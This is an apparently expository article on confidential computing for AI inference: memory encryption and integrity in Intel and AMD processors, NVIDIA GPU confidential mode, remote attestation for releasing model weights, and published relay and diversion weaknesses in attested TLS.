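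This structure is an integrity tree, and the counters on the chip are its root. An attacker can replace everything in main memory with old copies, but at some level the old MAC has to match a counter that the attacker can't change. If a check failed, the engine dropped the data and locked the memory controller, and the machine had to restart with new keys.

By default the engine reserved 128 MB of memory, but programs could use only 96 MB because the protection took up the rest. To verify one line when its own small cache was empty, the engine had to fetch six lines from main memory instead of one: the data, its MAC, its version counter and three levels of the tree.

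For the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example, the same design would need four more levels, since each level multiplies the protected memory by eight. A read could then take ten fetches. The MACs and version counters would take up another 35 GB, a quarter the size of the weights. Intel could have enlarged the on-chip storage instead, but Johnson and colleagues note that protected memory then grows only in proportion to that storage.

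### Why large servers gave up freshness

Johnson and colleagues, all Intel engineers, describe the server version of SGX as a trade between performance and security. Intel removed the tree and used AES-XTS alone. This raised the limit on protected memory per processor to 512 GB, from 256 MB on an earlier server generation, according to an Intel support page. In exchange, Intel gave up integrity and freshness against physical attacks, and the codebook problem returned because XTS has no version counter.

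Software still couldn't replace data in memory with an older copy, but this protection now depended entirely on access checks, which work by address. If two addresses led to the same physical memory cell, software could write through the unprotected one and bypass the checks. The tree would have detected this, so in its absence Intel added a bit to each line to show whether protected software had written it. Trusted firmware now also checks for addresses that share a memory cell when the machine starts.

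AMD's virtual machine encryption has never used an integrity tree. Its Reverse Map Table is much smaller, at 16 bytes for each 4 KB page, or 4 GiB for a terabyte of memory, and doesn't change every time a program writes data. However, it records who owns each page but not which version of the contents is current. AMD's 2020 white paper put attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (October 2025) confirmed that the company planned no countermeasures to such an attack.

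Intel did keep replay protection on the link between processors in multiprocessor servers. When one processor requests protected data from memory attached to another, the link also encrypts the messages and protects them against tampering. Preventing replay is far easier on the link than in memory, because messages arrive in order and each end needs to track only the current position in the sequence, whereas memory needs a version number for every line.

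### TDX's two integrity modes

In logical integrity mode, one of its two modes, TDX uses the ownership bit and no MAC. This stops hostile software, but Cheng and colleagues point out that someone with direct access to the memory chips can write anything, including the ownership bit, and can restore old copies of individual lines.

Cryptographic integrity mode adds a MAC to each line, which the memory controller computes at every write and checks at every read. If the check fails, the processor returns a fixed pattern and marks the line as poisoned. The check also helps against Rowhammer, an attack in which software accesses one row of memory so often that bits flip in the next row. Intel lists the mode as available on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores.

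The MAC is only 28 bits long (29 in parts of Intel's paper), so a random forgery would pass about once in 268 million attempts. Early SGX used a 56-bit MAC. Intel stores the new MAC in the spare bits that server memory provides for correcting errors. This avoids extra memory traffic but leaves less room for error correction, which makes the memory somewhat less reliable.

The MAC does not provide freshness. It depends on the ciphertext, the tweak, the ownership bit and the secret keys, and none of these records when the data was written. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a more scalable design, explains the consequence: an attacker can put back an old value with its old MAC, and the processor will accept the pair. (*SecScale* says that server SGX has such MACs, but Intel's 2021 comparison lists no integrity protection against physical attacks.)

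Intel's 2026 paper claims confidentiality, integrity and freshness against software attacks in both cryptographic and logical modes. Against physical attacks, it claims only partial confidentiality and no replay protection in either mode, with partial integrity in cryptographic mode and none in logical mode.

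## What is encrypted when the model runs on a GPU?

On an NVIDIA H100, encryption protects the model's weights and the user's prompts while they travel between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU then decrypts them and stores them as plaintext in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Access barriers stop the operator from reading that memory, and an attacker would have to open the chip package to tap it directly.

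The invoice agent's 140 GB model is too big for one H100, so suppose the company compresses it to one byte per weight. This shrinks it to 70 GB, which fits and leaves a little room for the KV cache.

### From the virtual machine to the GPU

At start-up, the weights are in the private memory of a confidential virtual machine, on a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The CPU blocks devices from private memory, so the GPU can't fetch the weights directly. NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the GPU, runs inside the virtual machine and copies the weights to a bounce buffer, a piece of shared memory that the virtual machine and the GPU can both reach. The driver has to encrypt the weights first, as with any data placed in shared memory.

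From the descriptions by Nertney and Mandakolathur and by Gu and colleagues, a block of weights makes the journey like this:

1. When the driver starts, it opens a session with the GPU using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. A Diffie-Hellman exchange gives both sides the same secret without sending that secret over the link.
2. Both sides derive a set of keys from the secret. The customer should also check the GPU's identity and firmware before sending it anything.
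3. The serving program requests a copy of the block to the GPU. NVIDIA's software encrypts the block on the CPU with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key, and calculates a tag that will reveal any tampering.
4. The software writes the ciphertext and the tag into the bounce buffer.
5. A copy engine, a GPU circuit that moves data, fetches them over PCIe.
6. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it into the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
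7. The GPU's cores read the plaintext weights and compute with them.

Results return by the reverse route. The copy engine encrypts them before they leave the protected region, and the software in the virtual machine decrypts them.

AES-GCM encrypts piece number i of a message as

C_i = P_i ⊕ E_K(IV, i)

Each piece is 16 bytes long, and the IV (initialisation vector) is a 96-bit number that changes with every message. This resembles the formula in early SGX, with a message number in place of the version counter. Sending the same weights twice produces different ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can't build a codebook. The sender and receiver count messages independently, so if an attacker resends an old message, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the wrong IV and the tag doesn't match. The link therefore provides the freshness that large servers no longer provide for main memory.

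AES-GCM is unsafe if an IV repeats under the same key, because anyone who XORs the two ciphertexts gets the XOR of the two plaintexts. NVIDIA's software can replace the keys before the IVs run out. But in release notes from August, NVIDIA (2025) listed this key rotation as unsupported on Blackwell GPUs and in the mode that combines several Hopper GPUs. In that Hopper mode, an application that uses up its IVs crashes, which prevents reuse, and the customer has to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

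### The security processors inside the GPU

NVIDIA publishes little about how the GPU does this. Gu and colleagues inferred it from patents, the open-source parts of the driver and their own observations of an H100, so some of the details are informed guesses.

Early in the boot sequence, the Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the GPU System Processor's firmware before letting the firmware run. The GPU System Processor then manages the rest of the chip and handles the GPU's side of the SPDM session.

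A separate processor called SEC2 appears to set up the protected region, switch the GPU into confidential mode and produce the signed report that customers check. It also wipes memory and verifies some of the commands sent to the GPU. SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so some of its own messages are exposed.

The copy engines do most of the encryption and decryption on the GPU. An H100 has eight logical copy engines (the ones software uses) for this purpose. Each has four keys, one for each direction of transfer at each of two software levels, the operating system and ordinary programs. These 32 keys, plus six for the GPU System Processor and six for SEC2, bring the session's total to 44, so a single leaked key would expose only part of the traffic.

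### The firewalls around GPU memory

Encrypting the link would not protect the data if the operator could read the GPU's memory directly. On an ordinary GPU, host software can read this memory and change the GPU's control registers through windows in the PCIe address space. In confidential mode, a firewall on PCIe blocks the host from the whole protected region of memory and from most registers. A second firewall, on NVLink, stops other GPUs from reading the protected region.

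Once a GPU compute engine has accessed the protected region, the hardware also prevents it from accessing any memory outside it. A copy engine can move data out of the region, but the hardware encrypts that data. NVIDIA adapted this idea from an older feature that stops programs from copying decrypted films out of GPU memory.

In confidential mode, NVIDIA also disables the GPU's debugging port and performance counters, which could leak information such as what a program is doing. Developers who need the counters can switch the GPU into a separate development mode. According to NVIDIA, a GPU in this mode fails attestation, so an operator shouldn't be able to pass it off as a fully protected one.

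Gu and colleagues tested the PCIe firewall by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register window, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. With the mode off, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero. This is strong evidence that the firewall hides nearly everything, but 1,042 locations still returned values. Some have to stay readable so the operator can manage the GPU. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether all 1,042 are harmless. Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain them.

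### Why the GPU needs a confidential CPU beside it

An AI service that uses a GPU also needs a CPU, which runs the serving program and the driver and holds a copy of the session keys. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor could copy those keys and decrypt the PCIe traffic, or read the weights and prompts before the software encrypted them.

NVIDIA therefore requires a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and for AMD it recommends the SEV-SNP version. Any weakness in the CPU's protection also weakens the GPU's protection.

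### What an attacker can still see in shared memory

Before confidential GPUs existed, researchers reconstructed AI models by recording traffic on memory and PCIe links. To prevent this, NVIDIA has to protect the commands sent to the GPU as well as the data. Its drivers were not designed to do that and exchange information with the GPU by several routes, each of which needed its own changes.

Gu and colleagues identified six routes and examined them on an H100 with an AMD host. They modified the open-source parts of the driver to record what it sent, and read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator would. Their tests exposed no weights or prompts, but the researchers found information that an attacker could observe or alter.

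**Management commands.** The driver and the GPU System Processor exchange commands and replies through two queues in shared memory. The driver encrypts the body of each command but leaves the headers and queue pointers in plaintext. To find the queues, an attacker must first locate an address table in the machine's memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so the attacker can search for it by checking whether each 4 KB page starts with its own address. For the 64 GB virtual machines in the study, this would take about 17 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly.

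The attacker can then follow the flow of commands and sometimes infer a command's type from its length. The attacker might also change the pointers to make the system skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues call this a possible partial loss of integrity, but they do not demonstrate an attack on a running model.

**Small memory transfers.** The GPU System Processor also moves small amounts of data between the driver and GPU memory. These transfers are encrypted, but an observer could estimate how much data is moving from how long they take. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 of them and found that transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes.

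**Memory faults.** When a program on the GPU tries to use an invalid address, the GPU sends the driver an encrypted report. The host can see a pointer that shows when a new report arrives. Faults are rare, so the researchers consider this risk low.

NVIDIA's unified memory system moves pages between CPU and GPU automatically. It encrypts its working commands, but sets up the channels for them through SEC2, whose queue pointers and completion signals are unprotected. An attacker could try to direct the GPU to different commands, but SEC2 should reject any altered commands because the driver signs the genuine ones.

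The driver signs its commands to erase freed GPU memory but doesn't encrypt them, so an attacker can see when memory is being wiped. SEC2 signals completion in plaintext, and an attacker can change that signal. In principle, a forged signal could cause the driver to treat a wipe as complete before it has finished.

The weights and prompts travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. Gu and colleagues couldn't verify this route because the relevant NVIDIA software is closed-source. They did see it fetch the expected keys and call standard encryption functions, which is consistent with NVIDIA's account. It is unknown whether the CUDA software leaves pointers or other metadata exposed, as some of the open-source code does.

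Gu and colleagues reported all of this to NVIDIA's security team but don't mention a reply. They note that older drivers reused another channel's key for memory wiping and that newer drivers have separate keys for it, but they don't present this change as a response to their work. One of the new keys is for encrypting data and was still unused, so they suspect NVIDIA may encrypt the wiping commands later.

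The study covered one GPU model, in single-GPU mode, with driver versions 550 and 570. Later drivers may behave differently. For a model owner, exposing this information is much less serious than leaking the weights, though it could help an attacker work out what the GPU is doing.

### Replacing the bounce buffer

Much of this exposure arises because the GPU can't reach private memory. Two PCIe standards would change that. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device into its protected area. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware at each end of the link.

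With both in use, a trusted component on the host would first authenticate the GPU over SPDM and pass evidence of its identity and firmware to the virtual machine. If the virtual machine accepted the GPU, the GPU could read the weights directly from private memory. The CPU's memory controller would decrypt the weights as it does for any read, the IDE circuits would encrypt them before they crossed PCIe, and the GPU would decrypt them on arrival. The IOMMU, which controls the memory that each device can reach, would block the GPU from accessing other virtual machines' memory.

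The weights would never enter shared memory, and transfers should be faster because the CPU's cores wouldn't have to encrypt the weights in software or make the extra copy. Mistakes should also be less likely, because programmers would no longer have to decide which data to encrypt. But the virtual machine would have to trust the GPU with direct access to its memory. With a bounce buffer, a faulty or compromised GPU can reach only the shared pages.

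Intel calls its version of this technology TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. The CPU and GPU must both support the standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper describes TDISP and IDE as an option for Blackwell in one part and as a future feature in another. They were apparently still unavailable some months later, since Gu and colleagues cite the notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, which limit both Hopper and Blackwell to bounce buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and its developers plan further support.

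### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

The H100 does not encrypt its HBM. While the invoice agent runs, its weights, its KV cache and the prompts it is processing are in plaintext there. NVIDIA considers this acceptable because HBM sits inside the GPU package, out of reach of common physical attack tools such as interposers. Leaving HBM unencrypted also lets the GPU use its memory at full speed.

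But someone who gets past the firewalls or the package can read the data. A thief who managed to probe the HBM connections of a running H100 would find usable weights, not the ciphertext they would find on the memory bus of a confidential CPU. Plaintext memory also has to be wiped before the host can access it again, because deleting a key would leave the data readable. SEC2 can reset the GPU and erase the session keys and the memory.

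In *Confidential LLM Inference*, a study from ETH Zurich, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) consider Intel's CPUs more secure than the H100 for this purpose, partly because the H100's HBM is in plaintext. Intel supported the study, but the difference in memory encryption is real.

They also write that NVIDIA's B100, from the Blackwell generation, introduces HBM encryption. They cite no source for this and did not test a B100, which no cloud provider then offered with confidential computing. NVIDIA's documents do not confirm the claim. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, which NVIDIA updated to cover Blackwell, describes encrypted NVLink but does not mention encrypted HBM. It refers to keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but it also covers Hopper, whose HBM is in plaintext, so the phrase does not show that Blackwell encrypts HBM.

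NVIDIA's release notes from the same month make the claim look doubtful. The entries for the B200, a Blackwell GPU for large data centres, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition are nearly identical, but NVIDIA mentions encrypting traffic with external memory only for the RTX PRO 6000. That card's memory chips are mounted on the circuit board, outside the GPU package, where an attacker could reach the wiring much more easily. NVIDIA may therefore have applied the same reasoning as on the H100, encrypting data that leaves the package and leaving HBM in plaintext.

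An omission from release notes isn't proof, however, so the question remains open for Blackwell. Until NVIDIA answers it clearly, a model owner should assume that a B200 holds the weights in plaintext. Even for the RTX PRO 6000, NVIDIA mentions only encryption in the release notes. It doesn't promise that the GPU would detect altered data or an old copy, which encryption alone doesn't do in CPU memory either.

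It is also unclear what Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, encrypts. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system, protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". That protection could be encryption or firewalls like those on the H100.

### Models that need several GPUs

The standard confidential mode allows only one GPU per virtual machine, so the company couldn't use it for the uncompressed model. For larger models on Hopper, NVIDIA offers Protected PCIe. This mode works only on air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic, and it assigns them all to one virtual machine. With a full-length KV cache, the model needs 183 GB, so three GPUs would be enough, but the company has to reserve all eight.

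In Protected PCIe mode, traffic between the CPU and GPUs still passes through encrypted bounce buffers, but traffic between GPUs crosses NVLink in plaintext. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. When a model is split across GPUs, they exchange intermediate results computed from the user's prompt, so a recording of this traffic could reveal private information. The weights are less exposed because each GPU can load its share over PCIe.

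No other customer can use those GPUs or switches while the virtual machine has them, and NVIDIA extended attestation to cover the switches. An attacker would therefore need to tap the connections inside the server or compromise a switch. Gu and colleagues point out that such an attacker could alter the data as well as read it.

GPUs could encrypt this traffic without special NVLink hardware. The sending GPU would encrypt the data and place it in the small unprotected part of its memory, and the receiving GPU would copy it and decrypt it into its own protected region. Each pair of GPUs would need its own keys, so a group of eight GPUs would need keys for 28 pairs. The extra copying would slow NVLink, whose main purpose is to move data quickly.

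Blackwell GPUs have encryption circuits in NVLink itself. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, they run at nearly full link speed. Software support came later. The August 2025 white paper describes virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but that month's release notes still listed support for only one GPU. A user later reports in the forum thread that eight B200s are working with NVLink encryption on driver 590, but this is one customer's experience, not an independent security test.

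NVIDIA plans to extend protection much further with the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it describes as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. After the delay with Blackwell, customers should check the release notes before assuming that a feature on a product page is ready to use.

The table summarises the protection in each GPU generation. The Hopper and Blackwell entries combine information from NVIDIA's documents, Gu and colleagues' findings, and the forum report.

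| System | Between CPU and GPU | NVLink | GPU memory | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | Encrypted through a bounce buffer, with some metadata exposed | Not used | Plaintext HBM behind access barriers | Generally available |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Encrypted through a bounce buffer | Plaintext | Plaintext HBM behind access barriers | Generally available, for eight GPUs only |
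| Blackwell B200 | Encrypted through a bounce buffer | Encrypted in hardware when several GPUs are used | HBM encryption unconfirmed | Single GPU generally available by August 2025; a user reports eight working on driver 590 |
| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 | Encrypted through a bounce buffer | Not used | Traffic to external memory encrypted | Supported since August 2025, single GPU only |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protected, according to NVIDIA | Protected, according to NVIDIA | Protected, according to NVIDIA; encryption unconfirmed | Advertised on NVIDIA's product page |

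### Other AI accelerators

Researchers have designed similar protection for other chips. Gu and colleagues cite work on IPUs, which are Graphcore's AI processors, and on NPUs, a broad class of chips built for neural networks. Other groups have worked on GPUs attached to Arm processors. However, customers may not be able to rent hardware that uses a published design. For example, Graviton, a 2018 proposal for confidential GPUs, required changes to NVIDIA's hardware that its designers could only emulate.

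Of the processors in elsiejang1's survey, only NVIDIA's GPUs had such protection built in. A developer using another company's accelerator can still run the CPU side in a confidential virtual machine, but that does not protect the weights once they reach the accelerator.

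## How can an owner check the machine before sending keys, weights or prompts?

An operator who wants a customer's weights can start an ordinary virtual machine with memory encryption off and tell the customer that it is on, which is easier than breaking the encryption. The customer can't check by querying the software inside, because an operator who controls an unprotected machine can make its software give any answer. The customer needs evidence signed with a key that never leaves the hardware, so that the operator can't get it.

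An owner can check the machine through remote attestation. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes the roles defined in RFC 9334, an internet standard. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier compares that evidence with expected values, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to send its secrets. The three writers work on Cocos AI, a platform for running AI on confidential virtual machines, where one client program is both verifier and relying party.

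### Measuring the software

A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from a piece of software. Nobody knows a practical way to find two programs with the same hash. Before a confidential virtual machine starts, trusted firmware hashes the initial contents of its memory. These may include little more than the code that starts the operating system, so each stage of the boot hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a running total:

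M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing one byte of any component, or loading the components in a different order, changes the final value. The developer can calculate the correct value, called the reference value, in advance.

The processor puts the initial measurement into a report, along with the firmware versions, an identifier for the chip, and settings such as whether the operator may debug the virtual machine. Software inside the virtual machine can also fill a 64-byte field called the report data, which the hardware signs without interpreting. AMD's chips derive the signing key from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware version, so a chip with old firmware can't sign a report with the key for a newer version.

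### Releasing the weights, step by step

Suppose a developer licenses its 70-billion-parameter model to the company with the invoice agent, which runs it on a rented machine.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key and uploads the ciphertext to the cloud. It gives the key to a key service, with a policy that lists the acceptable measurements, firmware versions and settings.
2. The operator starts the confidential virtual machine, and the firmware measures it.
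3. Software inside generates a public and a private key. It keeps the private key in protected memory and asks the key service for a nonce, a random number used only once.
4. The software hashes the public key together with the nonce, puts the result in the report data, and gets a signed report from the CPU.
5. NVIDIA's driver opens its encrypted session with the GPU and gets a second signed report, which covers the GPU's firmware and confidential mode.
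6. The verifier checks both signatures against certificates from the chip makers, recalculates the hash in the report data, and compares everything else with the reference values.
7. The key service encrypts the weight key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
8. The virtual machine recovers the weight key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU.

An unprotected machine fails at step 6 because no genuine chip will sign a report for it. A modified program has the wrong measurement, and an old report has the wrong nonce. The operator can copy the message in step 7, but only this virtual machine has the private key to decrypt it.

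The CPU's report doesn't normally identify the GPU. The verifier relies on the measured software to fetch the second report from the GPU it is using, so an error in that software could invalidate the check on both chips.

An operator that runs the key service could ignore the policy and release the key to any machine. A developer that distrusts the operator therefore has to run the service somewhere else or inside a separate TEE.

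### Encrypting a prompt to the software

An employee can protect a prompt in much the same way. The virtual machine publishes a public key and a report containing the key's hash. The employee's client program checks the report, encrypts the prompt with a fresh symmetric key, and encrypts that key with the public key. The client also includes another key for encrypting the reply. The provider's gateways can route the message to the right machine but can't read it.

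The client program has to do all this checking, and the provider often writes the client too. A dishonest provider could then distribute a version that skips the checks, unless outsiders can inspect the client as well as the server.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that a genuine chip, with particular firmware and settings, loaded software with a particular hash. The nonce shows that the report is new, and the report data connects the report to a key. All of this depends on the chip working properly. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a team at ETH Zurich forged reports on AMD's processors.

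Even a genuine report leaves several questions unanswered:

- **Is the code safe?** A program that copies every prompt to a public website has a hash like any other program. Attestation identifies the code, and somebody still has to read it.
- **What has happened since it started?** An attacker may have exploited a bug after the measurement, which would remain the same. Repeating the check helps only if the new report covers the part that changed.
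- **Which model is running?** The measurement of a generic loader doesn't cover weights that it fetches later. The loader would have to hash those too and add the result to the evidence.
- **Whose machine is it?** A standard report identifies a chip, not the building it is in or the company that owns it.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues write in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) that evidence about an agent's technical state doesn't show that the agent has the right permissions or that anyone can stop it.

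### Reproducible builds and public logs

A hash means little to someone who can't connect it to readable code. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, and therefore the same hash. Making a build reproducible takes some work, because compilers and packaging tools tend to insert timestamps or arrange files differently each time. An outside expert can then read the source and confirm that it produces the reference value.

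Experts can examine only the versions they know about, though. A provider could publish a clean version and run a different one for one targeted user. A public log of software images makes this much harder. The provider adds the hash of every release to a list that it can extend but not edit, and clients refuse to send data to software whose hash isn't on the list.

Clients don't need to download the whole list. The log arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, in which each parent is the hash of its two children:

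parent = H(left ‖ right)

The log's operator signs the hash at the top of the log's tree. To show that an image is in a log of about a million entries, the operator sends the 20 neighbouring 32-byte hashes along the path from that entry to the top, 640 bytes in total. The client uses them to recalculate the top hash and compares the result with the signed one. Other people also have to watch the log, because the operator could show a targeted user a different tree from the one everybody else sees.

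Logging leaves a record that the provider can't quietly remove, which should deter a company that cares about its reputation, but it doesn't prevent a bad release. If the provider publishes hashes without source code, researchers may learn that the software changed but struggle to find out how. Even when the source code is public, reviewers can miss a subtle flaw.

### Signing keys and revocation

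This chain of trust starts with the chip makers. Anyone with AMD's, Intel's or NVIDIA's root signing key could certify a fake chip that exists only in software. Customers have to trust these companies anyway, because the companies also design the hardware.

Chip makers also publish lists of revoked certificates, and a verifier that uses an outdated list may accept a key that an attacker has stolen. After a firmware flaw is discovered, the owner has to raise the minimum firmware version in its policy. The service stops if the owner does this before the operator has updated its machines, but vulnerable machines continue to receive keys until the policy changes. Only the owner can withdraw approval from old, flawed software images.

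One stolen chip key can undermine the scheme for every customer who accepts that model of chip. *Move fast, make shit*, a post on a personal blog, points out that the cloud provider decides which machine runs each job, so a dishonest provider could send a chosen victim's job to the compromised machine. Unmitigated Risk, a blog by a supporter of confidential computing, argues more broadly that attestation infrastructure does not work at scale.

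### Diversion to the wrong machine

Checking the report while opening a TLS connection suits many services because their software already uses TLS. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) argued that combining attestation with TLS would spare developers the difficult details of attestation, and presented a prototype for Intel's SGX. People now call this combination attested TLS.

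In ordinary TLS, the server presents a certificate from a recognised authority confirming that a long-term key belongs to a particular name, such as a company's web address. Intel's RA-TLS design replaces this certificate with attestation evidence. The client learns what software the server is running but no longer checks which server it is.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the invoice agent runs in a well-guarded data centre. An attacker buys a server with the same type of processor, runs the same software on it, and uses physical access to break its protection. The attacker then diverts the employee's connection to that server. The chip is genuine and the measurement is correct, so the client accepts the server and sends the invoice. Muhammad Usama Sardar, at TU Dresden, has led most of the recent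 work on this problem.

The failure is in server authentication, the client's assurance that it has reached the server it meant to reach. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura conclude that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could be enough to attack every attested TLS connection. They found the weakness in RA-TLS and in a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The IETF and the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group have acknowledged the weakness, according to Sardar's talk abstract.

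A client could accept only chips on an approved list, and Cocos AI's policy file already has a field for the chip's identifier. But somebody has to supply the right identifiers and keep them current, and participants in the IETF discussion have asked how that would work. *TEE Anchor* (2026) instead proposes proving which organisation a machine belongs to, so that the client can accept only machines from organisations it trusts to prevent physical attacks. That is reasonable for a user who fears outsiders, but much less useful to a developer who is trying to protect its weights from the operator.

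### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet then studied the relay attack, in which the client receives genuine evidence from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. They started from a model in which they had already fixed diversion. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) treats the two attacks as one, but they need different fixes.

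A TLS connection starts with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, like the session between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU. The client sends a value g^a, the server sends g^b, and the shared secret is g^ab. Both sides derive temporary keys from it to protect the rest of the handshake, and later a second set of keys for the actual data. An attacker between client and server has one connection to each, with different secrets. The evidence should expose this. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, states the requirement roughly as follows:

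If the client accepts a piece of evidence that the server produced, the connection on which the client accepts it has the same secret as the connection on which the server produced it.

This requirement has three levels. The secret is g^ab at level 1, the client's handshake key at level 2, and the client's key for application data at level 3. Each level implies the ones below it. Level 3 matters most for prompts and weight keys because the application key encrypts them.

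The researchers examined intra-handshake attestation, in which the server produces the report during the handshake, and tested seven values that a server might put in the report data. The "early exporter" in the table is a value calculated from the client's first message.

| | Value in the report data | Used by, according to the researchers' September draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | None listed (Meta's AI in April) |
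| 2 | Separate attestation nonce from the client | None listed |
| 3 | Early exporter | None listed |
| 4 | Server's public key | None listed |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An early version of an IETF draft |

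None of the seven designs prevented relay attacks. Miladinovic and colleagues checked them with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and report that every design failed even level 1. None of the values depends on g^ab, which is their common defect. Designs of this kind seem unable to reach level 3, because the server sends its evidence before the application key exists.

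The difficulty of the attack depends on what the report is bound to. If the report contains only the client's nonce, the attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine server and present the resulting report as its own. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also has to steal the matching private key. It can then sign its own handshake with the client, and the client will encrypt its data for the attacker.

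### The affected systems and a dispute over severity

CVE-2026-33697, the vulnerability record that came out of this work, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors. CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* repeats the explanation that the attestation evidence depends on the temporary key but not on the TLS channel. The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) lists no complete workaround, only precautions such as updating firmware and tightening the attestation policy.

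Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but argue that the attack is difficult. Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, and an attacker would have to extract that key from the TEE and also intercept the network traffic. The CVE record also lists the attack as complex and requiring local access. An attacker who can already read the TEE's memory may not need a relay, because the prompt will arrive in that memory anyway.

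The researchers reply that a key can leak without a break in the hardware's isolation. A bug in the program might reveal it, or another system might have supplied the key and kept a copy. Poor random numbers could also make a key predictable, and Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. These failures are realistic, and attestation would not reveal them to the client. Still, a relay attack that requires a stolen key is less urgent than one that requires only forwarding a nonce.

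In April, Sardar listed Meta's system for private AI processing under the first binding, which doesn't include the server's key. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed the system extensively without finding the problem, though it did not use formal methods such as ProVerif. By September the researchers had moved Meta's updated specification to the sixth binding, which would force an attacker to steal a key, but they still considered Meta and Contrast vulnerable.

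Others have abandoned the approach. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its implementation in July 2026, and the IETF draft was withdrawn a day later. In September, Privasys, another vendor, switched to attestation after the handshake.

Sardar and colleagues' September draft lists 14 published advisories against intra-handshake attestation, some of them critical, but that count overstates the number of separate flaws. Three entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw, and the highest-rated one concerns Contrast policies that failed to detect some substituted software images, not the binding of evidence to a connection. The draft is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. The relay result is better supported, since the research conference ESORICS accepted the paper after peer review and several vendors have confirmed the problem.

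### The proposed repairs

One repair keeps attestation inside the handshake. The server already signs a message called CertificateVerify to prove it has its private key. The researchers propose adding a value that ties the evidence to the handshake's secrets, which reaches level 2. Cocos AI plans to adopt this repair and may later move attestation to after the handshake.

The draft *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer and colleagues, 2026) also keeps attestation in the handshake, and adds a new binding and an option to repeat attestation later. Sardar and colleagues object that the binding still contains no shared secret, and that if the later attestation stops relay attacks, the one in the handshake only adds complexity.

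Sardar prefers to finish an ordinary TLS handshake first and then send the evidence through the encrypted channel. The application keys exist by then, so the evidence can depend on them. An IETF draft he co-wrote does this with exported authenticators, an existing TLS feature for proving identity on an open connection. In April he listed no known attacks on this approach, but its formal analysis was still under way. The minutes of a November 2025 meeting of the IETF's SEAT working group note that the connection works before attestation has finished, so something has to stop the application from sending secrets too early.

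*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing applications, certificates or TLS libraries. It would suit companies with a lot of existing software. Its developers tested it on a virtual machine protected by Hygon's CSV technology, not on the AMD and Intel systems in the CVE.

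The vendor Anjuna recommends completing attestation before any session begins. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) describes giving a shared secret only to machines that pass attestation, then using that secret to open the private connection. This approach, which Anjuna sells, resembles the weight release above. It avoids the timing problem, but the secret still has to reach the right machine, and someone who steals it from any approved machine can impersonate the others.

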